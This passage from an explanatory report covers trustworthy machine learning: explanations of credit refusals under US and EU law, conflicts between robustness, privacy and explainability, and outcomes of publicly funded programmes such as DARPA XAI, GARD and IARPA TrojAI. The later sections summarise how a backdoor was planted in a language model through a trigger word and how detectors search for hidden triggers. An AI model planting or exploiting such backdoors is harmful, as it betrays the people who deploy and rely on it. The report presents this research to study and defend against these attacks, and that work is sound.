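Showing the nine people three kinds of explanation together did not reliably correct them, and some took apparent agreement between charts as proof that they had been right. A chatbot worked better when it first told people why the chart could not answer their question and then showed one that could. After using it, people recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions for one chart and 60.6% for the other. They also did better on the questions the charts did answer, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell".

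### Which readers benefit

The evidence on whether explanations help developers consists mostly of individual successes, such as when doctors found the asthma error in a pneumonia model by reading its curves. These cases show that explanations can expose faults, but not how often developers miss a fault or see one that isn't there. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists.

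Researchers have run more controlled studies on professionals than on any other group, and these show that explanations improve decisions slightly on average, with larger gains in some visual tasks. Studies of people subject to a decision mostly measure understanding and trust. A loan applicant needs to know whether an explanation helps her correct a mistake or get a loan later, but few studies follow people long enough to find out.

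Controlled studies of auditors are even rarer. Since a dishonest company can fool LIME and SHAP, auditors will usually learn more from testing the model themselves than from the company's explanations.

### What a refused borrower learns

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

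A typical letter therefore lists a few stock phrases, such as "length of employment". Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter does not have to tell her how much longer she would need to stay in her job, or whether staying longer would be enough.

The lender also has some freedom in choosing the reasons, because the commentary allows it to compare an applicant with those who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose a woman gets 12 points for her payment record, where the average is 20 among those who just passed and 15 among all applicants. She gets 5 points for the age of her accounts, where the averages are 10 and 12. Compared with those who just passed, she is 8 points short on payment record and 5 on account age, so her payment record is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 3 points short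 on payment record and 7 on account age, so the age of her accounts is the main reason. The main reason again depends on the choice of baseline, and either letter would be lawful.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule for many lenders, told them in 2022 that they must give specific reasons even when they use complex models. In January 2025 it reported that examiners had directed some lenders to test whether their methods identified the true principal reasons. Without this test, a lender can't be sure the reasons in its letters are accurate.

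Under EU law, the applicant has to ask for an explanation. The table compares the US rule with one provision of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and one of its AI Act.

| | US Regulation B | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Refusals of credit, with or without a model | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person decides |
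| Who acts first | The lender | The applicant | The applicant |
| What she can get | Specific principal reasons | Meaningful information about the logic involved | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU clarified the GDPR right to an explanation of automated decisions in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

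The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. In Haag's meta-analysis such explanations did not improve accuracy, but the participants were making decisions rather than trying to overturn one. For a refused applicant, a statement that repaying £800 would have got her the loan is much more useful than the phrase "proportion of balances to credit limits".

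A bank might try to avoid the GDPR duty by having an employee sign each refusal. The same court limited this tactic in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 goes further because it also covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help. But it applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, so the postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 probably delays it in practice. A separate EU consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation and human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them.

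These rights are broader than the American one, but their effects are harder to assess because European lenders answer individual requests and outsiders rarely see the replies. An applicant who doesn't know she can ask may get no reasons at all.

### What a cleared medical device discloses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, and it publishes a summary of the evidence for many of them. Lin and colleagues examined the summaries of 691 devices authorised up to 2023 in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Of these summaries, 46.7% did not report the study design, 53.3% omitted the size of the training sample and 95.5% gave no demographic information. Only three devices had reported patient health outcomes.

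These summaries describe how a manufacturer tested a device rather than why the device produced a particular result, and the test information may be more useful. The clinicians who followed the biased pneumonia model could have protected their patients if they had known it was unreliable for people over 80. With heat maps, they had to infer this from one X-ray at a time, whereas they could have read it directly from a table of error rates by age. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance with an example of a "model card", a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits.

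Under US law, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so the heat map experiments don't test it directly. But they cast doubt on the assumption behind it, that professionals who can see the basis for a model's output will notice when that basis is bad.

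### Reasons as a means of appeal

Supporters of a right to explanation reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing. An applicant refused a loan wants to know whether the bank used a false record or an unlawful reason, and needs something specific to challenge. She doesn't need help predicting who will repay. A judge's written reasons serve a similar purpose, and they are worth keeping even if they don't make the judge more accurate.

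Errors in credit reports are common enough for this to matter. In a 2013 US Federal Trade Commission study, about 1,000 people checked their credit reports with expert help. One in five found an error that a credit bureau then corrected, and about one in twenty saw their scores rise enough that they might get a cheaper loan. Participants had the full report and an expert's help, so the study doesn't show that a refusal letter alone would have led them to the error.

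A regulator can also use reasons to hold the bank to account. It can test a specific reason, such as card debt, against the model, but not a letter that says only that the bank considered many factors.

This argument is a good defence of explanations that are true and specific enough to check, but not of every explanation lenders send. Its supporters could test it by comparing how many applicants challenge a refusal after receiving different letters, and how many of them win. A vague letter that satisfied an applicant would score well in a survey, but it could stop her from finding the error that led to the refusal.

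## Whether one system can be robust, private and explainable

Most papers test one protection on one model, against the attack it is meant to stop. The hypothetical bank needs robustness, privacy and explanations together, and a method that provides one can weaken another. For example, a letter that explains a refusal to an applicant may also help a stranger learn about the bank's model or its past customers.

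### Robust models remember more

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer everywhere within a distance r of each training record. Because the training covers only the area around those records, the model may respond differently to new ones. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured how much this difference helps membership inference. Their simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model is very confident about it. Another alters the record before checking the model's confidence. This second attack exploits a large gap in robustness, since the robust CIFAR-10 model withstood attacks on 96% of its training photographs but only 47% of new ones.

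The better attacker guessed correctly 57.4% of the time against an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 75.7% of the time against the adversarially trained model. Random guessing would give 50%, so adversarial training made the attacker's advantage about 3.5 times as large. On a small set of face photographs, one certified defence made the advantage 4.5 times as large. Stronger protection also leaked more, with the attacker's success rising from 66.5% at r = 2 to 72.4% at r = 4 and 75.7% at r = 8 on the 255-level colour scale.

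Certified defences did not increase leakage on a set of clothing pictures, but only because the models had learned little. One classified just 75% of its own training images correctly. The problem extended beyond images, as adversarial training roughly doubled the attacker's advantage on motion data from smartphones.

Song and colleagues leave open whether robustness and privacy fundamentally conflict. Their results suggest that much of the conflict comes from models performing better on their training records than on new ones, a gap that more data can narrow. Today's best robust models train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images and may leak less about each real image, but the 2019 tests can't show whether they do.

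### What an explanation gives away

Suppose the bank uses a simple model that predicts the probability of repayment, p, and explains each decision by the gradient. For each input, the gradient is p(1 − p) times a fixed weight. p(1 − p) is 0.24 when p is 0.6 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Even if the bank keeps p secret, the membership attacker can therefore use the size of the gradient to infer what they want to know, which is how confident the model was.

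*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) was the first extensive analysis of how explanations can leak private information. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of later work, raw gradients generally leaked more than Integrated Gradients, which combines gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

Counterfactual explanations can help someone copy the model. Suppose a refused applicant has an income of 2 and debts of 3, in standardised units, and the bank writes to him that the nearest application it would approve has an income of 3 and debts of 1. If the model is linear and "nearest" means the shortest straight-line distance, the suggested change is at right angles to the boundary between approval and refusal. He can then work out from this one letter that the bank approves anyone whose income minus twice their debts is at least 1. Copying a complex model takes many more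 letters, but a fraudster who has a good copy can use it to develop attacks without the bank noticing.

Interpretable models can have these leaks too. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes a study in which membership inference worked better on decision trees than on black-box models. A tree can keep splitting customers into smaller groups until one branch describes a single person. A ten-item scorecard fitted to 100,000 customers has little room to store anyone's record, so the finding probably applies more to large trees than to scorecards.

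Private training can limit what explanations reveal about past customers. Cresswell (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that later processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken its guarantee. An explanation computed only from a privately trained model and the applicant's own data is therefore covered by the same ε. But if the bank uses SHAP with real past customers as the baseline, it uses their records again, outside the guarantee. The bank could add noise to the explanation, which would lower its quality, or use an invented customer as the baseline. Neither choice stops anyone from copying the model, because differential privacy protects the customers' records, not the model's decision rule.

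### Side effects of private training

Private training clips gradients, shortening any that exceed a set limit, and unusual customers tend to have large ones. Suppose a batch contains 95 typical customers with gradients of length 0.5 and five from a rare group with gradients of length 5. Clipping at a limit of 1 reduces the rare group's share of the total length from 34% to less than 10%. The model then learns more slowly from the people it predicts worst. Cresswell identifies this uneven clipping as the main reason private training widens gaps in accuracy between groups.

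Private training can also make a model easier to fool. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, review evidence that such training leaves training records closer to the boundary between classes, so a smaller change can push them across. It can also hide the gradient, which makes the model look more robust than it is. At least one study obtained robust models with suitable training settings, so the conflict may be avoidable. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found a similar pattern for three defences that don't use differential privacy, where less leakage went with lower robustness to adversarial examples.

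Secure aggregation creates a different problem when several banks train a model together, because it hides each bank's update from the server. Suppose nine banks send updates that add up to 18, and a tenth, controlled by a fraudster, sends −20. A server that receives each update separately can discard the −20. With secure aggregation, it receives only the total of −2, which may look like an ordinary result. Each bank could attach a cryptographic proof that its update lies within an agreed limit, but the fraudster could still send the most harmful update within that limit. Alternatively, a program inside confidential hardware could inspect the updates without revealing them to anyone, provided the banks trust the hardware.

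### When one protection helps another

Private training limits the influence of each record, so it should also limit the effect of false records planted by an attacker. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. They planted a backdoor by adding a meaningless word to some of the 67,349 training sentences and giving those sentences the attacker's chosen label. The table shows how often the word later produced that label. The last column gives the results for a filter designed to remove such words.

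| Planted sentences | No defence | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

Private training stopped the small attack but not the large one. It reduced accuracy by up to 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1, while the filter reduced it by about two. Privacy losses add up across records, so at ε = 1 a group of 67 sentences has a combined ε of 67, which is far too large for a meaningful guarantee. The protection against 67 sentences has therefore only been shown by experiment, and an attack designed with private training in mind might overcome it.

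Robustness can make explanations clearer, because adversarial training discourages a model from relying on faint patterns spread over many inputs. Duddu and colleagues cite work showing that the gradients of robust image models are easier for people to interpret. But they report that these clearer gradients help attackers reconstruct training data, so improving explanations can weaken privacy.

The mathematics of differential privacy can also certify robustness. If a model adds enough noise to an image, a small change to the pixels can barely alter the probabilities of its answers, just as one record can barely alter the result of private training. This guarantee does not protect the privacy of the people in the training data. Song and colleagues tested a defence of this kind and found that attackers could more easily tell whether a record had been used in training.

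### Predicting the conflicts

Duddu and colleagues surveyed how seven defences affect eight risks. The table gives their findings for the methods and attacks most relevant here.

| Method added | Altered inputs | Poisoned training data | Membership inference | Copying the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Harder | Still possible | Easier | Easier |
| Private training | Usually easier | Evidence conflicts | Harder | Not studied |
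| Explanations | Easier | Easier | Easier | Easier |

They propose that most of these effects arise because defences change how closely a model fits its training data and how much it memorises. To predict an effect, a researcher looks for a factor that the defence changes and the attack depends on. For instance, adversarial training widens the difference between how a model behaves on training records and on other records. Membership inference exploits that difference, so leakage should rise.

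The factors often have opposing effects. Private training makes training records harder to tell from others, which should reduce leakage, but it also moves them closer to the boundary, which should increase it. The researcher has to judge which effect matters more. The framework's predictions match most published results, but the team built it from much the same literature, so new predictions are a better test.

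An experiment on census records supported one prediction, that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data. An attacker who saw only explanations tried to tell whether women made up half or a tenth of the data. The attacker was right up to 81% of the time with 15 inputs per person, and at most 60% with 35. The team concluded that more inputs reduce the leak. But the number of inputs doesn't fully explain it, because in the team's separate test of model size, which used all 42 inputs, the attacker was right 70% to 74% of the time against the largest network.

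Tests of two properties at a time can't show what happens when a developer combines all three. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) comes close to testing all three. It adds differential privacy to the model, to the program that generates counterfactuals, or to both, and examines how this affects accuracy, explanations and an attacker's attempts to copy the model. It does not add a defence against altered inputs. In Europe, ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023) lists the relationships among robustness, privacy, explainability and fairness as a research challenge.

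### A loan system with all three

The bank could build a scorecard with all three properties today. It would choose ten yes-or-no items from experience, such as whether the applicant missed a payment last year, because searching customer records for the best ten would use some of the privacy budget. For each item, it would sort past customers into four groups by whether the item applied to them and whether they repaid, then set the points from the number in each group.

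Each customer's loans are combined into one record, so she adds one to only one count per item. If the bank sets ε to 0.1 for each item, for a total of 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 14. A count of 2,000 would typically vary by about 45 through chance alone, so the added noise hardly matters. For a count of 40, though, an error of 14 is more than a third. Points for an item that applies to few people would therefore be unreliable, and the bank would do better to leave the item out and let a loan officer consider it.

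Robustness comes from checking the inputs. Suppose tax and credit records confirm eight of the items, and an applicant could lie about the other two, which are worth 3 and 4 points. Lying can add at most 7 points. If the bank approves loans at 60 points, an applicant who scores 67 or more would qualify even without those 7 points. Staff would check the two items for anyone who scores between 60 and 66. Unlike the usual robustness certificates, this guarantee covers large lies, but it fails if someone also forges the tax or credit records.

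The scorecard itself is the explanation. The bank calculates the points from the noisy counts alone, so a refusal letter that lists the points reveals no more about past customers than ε allows.

The bank would give up some accuracy, because scoring each item separately counts overlapping evidence twice and misses combinations that a complex model could use. It would also give up secrecy, since rivals could copy the scorecard and applicants could learn which answers earn points. Checking borderline cases would take staff time.

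If that loss of accuracy were too great, the bank could try training a neural network with both adversarial and private methods. Training would alter each record, compute the gradient, clip it and add noise. Each altered record depends only on the original and the current model, so the privacy guarantee and its limit on membership leakage stay the same. But the bank would have to measure the combined loss of accuracy on its own data.

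The closest evidence comes from Waheed and colleagues, who trained models on census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. At r = 0.1, accuracy under attack was 21% for an ordinary model and 76% for an adversarially trained one, with no loss on unaltered records. A model that always answered "no" would do about as well under attack, because about three quarters of people in the usual version of this dataset earn less than $50,000, so this result is not clearly better than those on images. At r = 0.03, the adversarially trained model reached 80%, a small improvement over always answering "no". The team did not measure membership inference on these models or combine adversarial training with private training.

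The scorecard covers only the lending decision. The bank would still want to keep its fraud check secret, because explaining why a forged payslip failed would help the forger make a better one. The language-model assistant can't offer all three properties either, so the bank would still have to check any figures the assistant copied from documents before they reached the scorecard.

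## Whether publicly funded research has reached deployed systems

The argument for public funding assumes that grants produce methods that companies would not have developed, and that someone uses them. AI Forge is too new to test this, but several earlier programmes have finished or nearly finished. A grant can lead to papers, trained people, shared tools and standards, or products in use. A refused loan applicant, for example, benefits only from products in use, although the other results may lead to such products years later. The earlier programmes produced many papers and some good tools. The clearest customer for those tools so far is the US Department of Defense, which had paid for much of the research.

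### Explanations for analysts, software for testers

DARPA's explainable AI programme, XAI, ran from 2017 to 2021. It was meant to help users judge when to trust an AI system's recommendations, for example when the system recommends that an intelligence analyst investigate some activity. Eleven teams developed explanation methods and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. About 12,700 people took part in the experiments, whereas most papers on explainable AI include no test on people.

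DARPA had planned to test the methods on one of two shared problems, which would have made them easier to compare. It dropped that plan so that the teams could explore a wider range of tasks, and its evaluators scored how well each team had designed its experiments. The scoring probably led to better experiments, but prospective users can't tell from the scores which method to adopt. The psychology team was supposed to produce a computational model of explanation but produced only descriptive ones. In 2021, the programme's managers wrote that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that the field still needed established measures of whether an explanation works. They had initially assumed that explainable models would be less accurate, but they reported some evidence that training a system to explain itself can make it more accurate.

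In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA promised a software toolkit that others could refine for military or commercial use. One result is XAITK, which the software company Kitware maintains. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024), XAITK became part of JATIC, a Pentagon programme that supplies software for testing AI models. After the first phase, Kitware received a further $2.2 million for a year's work on XAITK and a second toolkit, which tests image models under realistic disturbances.

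XAITK, which produces saliency maps for image models, found a customer in JATIC, but for a different purpose. JATIC offers it to people who test models rather than to analysts who act on the models' outputs. In November 2024, three years after XAI ended, Kitware still described wider use in operational settings as a goal. Kitware is a contractor describing its own product, and it doesn't say how many people use it.

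### Tools for testing defences

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme sought defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA's Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs JATIC. DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024.

State-of-the-art defences still fail often, and the testing tools from DARPA's GARD programme may prove more useful than the defences themselves. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists a testbed called Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a benchmark dataset and training materials. Researchers can use Armory to run known attacks against a defence, then change the scenario and check whether the defence still works. This leaves less excuse for weak testing, although known attacks are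 no substitute for adaptive ones.

JATIC's developers copied Armory in 2023 and adapted it. Two Six Labs' *Open Source Strategy* set out a plan for JATIC's version to replace the original by the end of that year. IBM worked with JATIC on an extension of ART for military uses such as drones and surveillance. Armory and ART are free to download, so a bank could test its fraud detector with them, although it would have to supply attacks suited to its own data.

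### Looking for hidden triggers

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. Agencies and companies often get models from outside suppliers and can't inspect the training. Research teams submitted detection programs, evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen, and NIST published the scores on a leaderboard.

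The teams settled on two approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large models. The other, trigger inversion, searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing and was arguably the most successful approach in the competition. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, write that detectors built for images often fail on language, and that the problem of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains unsolved. They also found that clean models can pick up accidental shortcuts that resemble backdoors, which caused false alarms.

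A detector's high leaderboard score may not carry over to other tampered models. In a round on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from tampered ones whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tested the detectors on 12 tampered models with less reliable triggers. The detectors' scores changed by very different amounts, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. An unreliable trigger may still be enough for an attacker who can try it many times. However, twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, less reliable triggers made little difference to most detectors.

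The final report lists the programme's publications in an appendix. Reese and colleagues say the programme proved that its tools can help secure deployed systems. When they discuss the programme's effect on business and government, they warn of dangers and recommend precautions but do not name any organisation that uses the detectors. Intelligence agencies might use the detectors without disclosing it.

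### A working chip without a market

DARPA's DPRIVE programme funded hardware to speed up homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't read. Intel was one of the contractors, and it said its partner Microsoft would bring the technology into commercial use when it was ready. About five years later, the work had produced Heracles, an encrypted-computing chip that Intel demonstrated in early 2026. Heracles was at least 1,074 times as fast as a 24-core server processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*. In the demonstration, a voter checked that an encrypted database had recorded her ballot correctly. Techstrong IT reports that the check took microseconds on Heracles and milliseconds on an ordinary server.

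The most tangible result of these programmes is DPRIVE's Heracles chip, which is still a prototype. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls it a proof of concept and notes that few companies have encrypted computing jobs to run on it. Companies avoid such jobs because they are slow, so chip makers have few customers for hardware that would speed them up. Public money can break this deadlock by paying for the first chip, but the benefit depends on someone then writing software for the chip and buying it.

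### Prizes, a university centre and a drug-company consortium

In 2022 the UK and US governments launched prize challenges for privacy-preserving federated learning. Contestants worked on detecting financial crime, predicting a person's risk of infection in a pandemic, or both. NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges* reports that judges chose 12 technical papers from 76 entries and awarded $157,000. The full prize pool was $1.6 million, according to NIST. The governments announced the final winners in March 2023, but no bank or health service appears to have announced that it uses a winning entry. The contestants worked with artificial data, so a bank adopting their methods would still have to connect them to real payment systems and reach legal agreements with other banks.

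In 2018, NSF set up the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led by Penn State, with nearly $10 million over five years. The money supported researchers at several universities, and part of the project continued at Wisconsin under a $3.4 million award. According to HigherGov, that award's end date moved from September 2024 to 30 September 2026.

In *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues (2022) report that the center produced more than 50 publications and 65 keynotes and distinguished lectures. They also list undergraduate research places, training for schoolteachers, summer camps and a new research conference, but no products.

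One finding from the centre's publicly funded research on robustness could help companies directly. Network traffic has to obey certain rules. For example, a connection that sent no packets can't have carried any data. McDaniel and colleagues found that up to 80% of the adversarial examples from leading attacks broke such rules. Making the invalid examples obey the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy. This supports the complaint that researchers study attacks that could not happen. The hypothetical bank could use the same idea to reject any application in which the total debt is smaller than one of the loans listed.

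European projects have had similar results. CORDIS's *Security and Privacy Accountable Technology Innovations, Algorithms, and machine Learning* describes SPATIAL, an EU project on opaque AI in cybersecurity that aims to influence regulation and standards. MELLODDY came closer to deployment. From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies used federated learning to train joint models on their own confidential test results. The EU paid part of the €18.4 million budget. Unlike the prize contestants, the companies used real data and could apply the resulting models to their own drug research. But MELLODDY was a fixed-term research project, so it doesn't show that the companies would pay to run such a system permanently.

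### What the funders measured

The table compares the results that each US-funded programme reported with the use that others are known to have made of its work.

| Programme | Results reported | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| XAI | Participants in experiments, quality of study design, software | Part of the Pentagon's software for testing AI |
| GARD | Tools released and handed over | Part of the Pentagon's software for testing AI |
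| TrojAI | Detection scores, publications | No user named |
| DPRIVE | Speed of the chip | Demonstrations |
| UK–US prizes | Entries and winners | None announced |
| Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning | Publications, lectures, teaching | No product listed |

These are sensible measures of research, but they reveal little about adoption. DARPA could ask how many models military testers have examined with Armory, how many faults they found, and whether anyone fixed them. Those figures would be easy to collect and would show whether the tool made any deployed system safer.

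Trained people may be the most valuable result and are the hardest to trace. A student who learned at a publicly funded centre how to break defences might later stop a bank from buying a bad one. McDaniel and colleagues count the undergraduates who took part in research but do not report where they went to work.

### Whether companies would have built it anyway

A tool in use is good evidence for public funding only if, without that funding, it would not exist or would have come much later. IBM had created ART before GARD adopted it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, says the programme took the existing library and "made it better". GARD therefore deserves credit for improving ART, but not for all of it. It deserves more credit for Armory, which was built for the programme. XAI also entered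 an existing field, as researchers had developed LIME and early methods of visualising neural networks before DARPA chose the programme's teams.

Heracles is better evidence for public funding. Intel had little commercial reason to spend five years developing such a chip on its own, because it had so few likely customers. But several start-ups are also developing hardware for encrypted computing, so some investors evidently expect a market, and a similar chip might have appeared later without DARPA's money.

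Google deployed federated learning on its Gboard keyboard without a grant. It benefited from better typing suggestions, and because it controlled the keyboard and the servers, it could test a method on real users, measure the result and release the method without persuading another organisation.

Entrants in the prize challenges had to use much the same technique in a harder setting. Banks that want to detect money laundering together have no common owner, and each bears legal risk while the others share the benefit. A company is less likely to solve that problem alone, so the case for public funding is stronger. But the prizes rewarded a technical solution, and the banks would also have needed someone to negotiate the agreements and run the system.

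This comparison is somewhat biased in favour of companies. Public programmes have to report on work that led nowhere, while a company can abandon a failed project without telling anyone. Company researchers also build on published university work, so a product may have benefited from grants that the comparison leaves out.

### Why results stall

TrojAI's researchers had trouble getting access to the models that matter most. They could begin work on large language models only after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, about three years into the programme. Reese and colleagues say the programme did not cover AI agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than seven billion parameters. By January 2026, when they published their findings, companies were selling all three. The evaluators also found it harder to produce enough clean and tampered examples as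 models grew.

Detectors also tended to fit each round's particular set of models. Teams spent much of their effort tuning for the next test, and many detectors were very sensitive to details such as the number of training passes. A longer programme might not have fixed this, but Reese and colleagues write that it "feels that TrojAI is ending too soon" and expect other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue the work. AI Forge's 12-month projects are much shorter than XAI or TrojAI, so their results are even more likely to need another funder before they are ready to use.

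According to Kitware, different Pentagon programmes build their own testing tools, with little guarantee that the tools are mature or work together. A team with a good prototype may therefore have to adapt it separately for each customer.

JATIC deals with part of this problem by paying contractors to maintain the software and make it work with other tools. Research grants rarely cover this work because it produces few new papers. JATIC's support probably explains why XAITK and Armory outlasted the programmes that funded them. For the hypothetical bank, a public body might similarly maintain attack tests for loan and fraud models and update them as fraudsters change their methods. Small banks could then use the tests without each hiring a research team.
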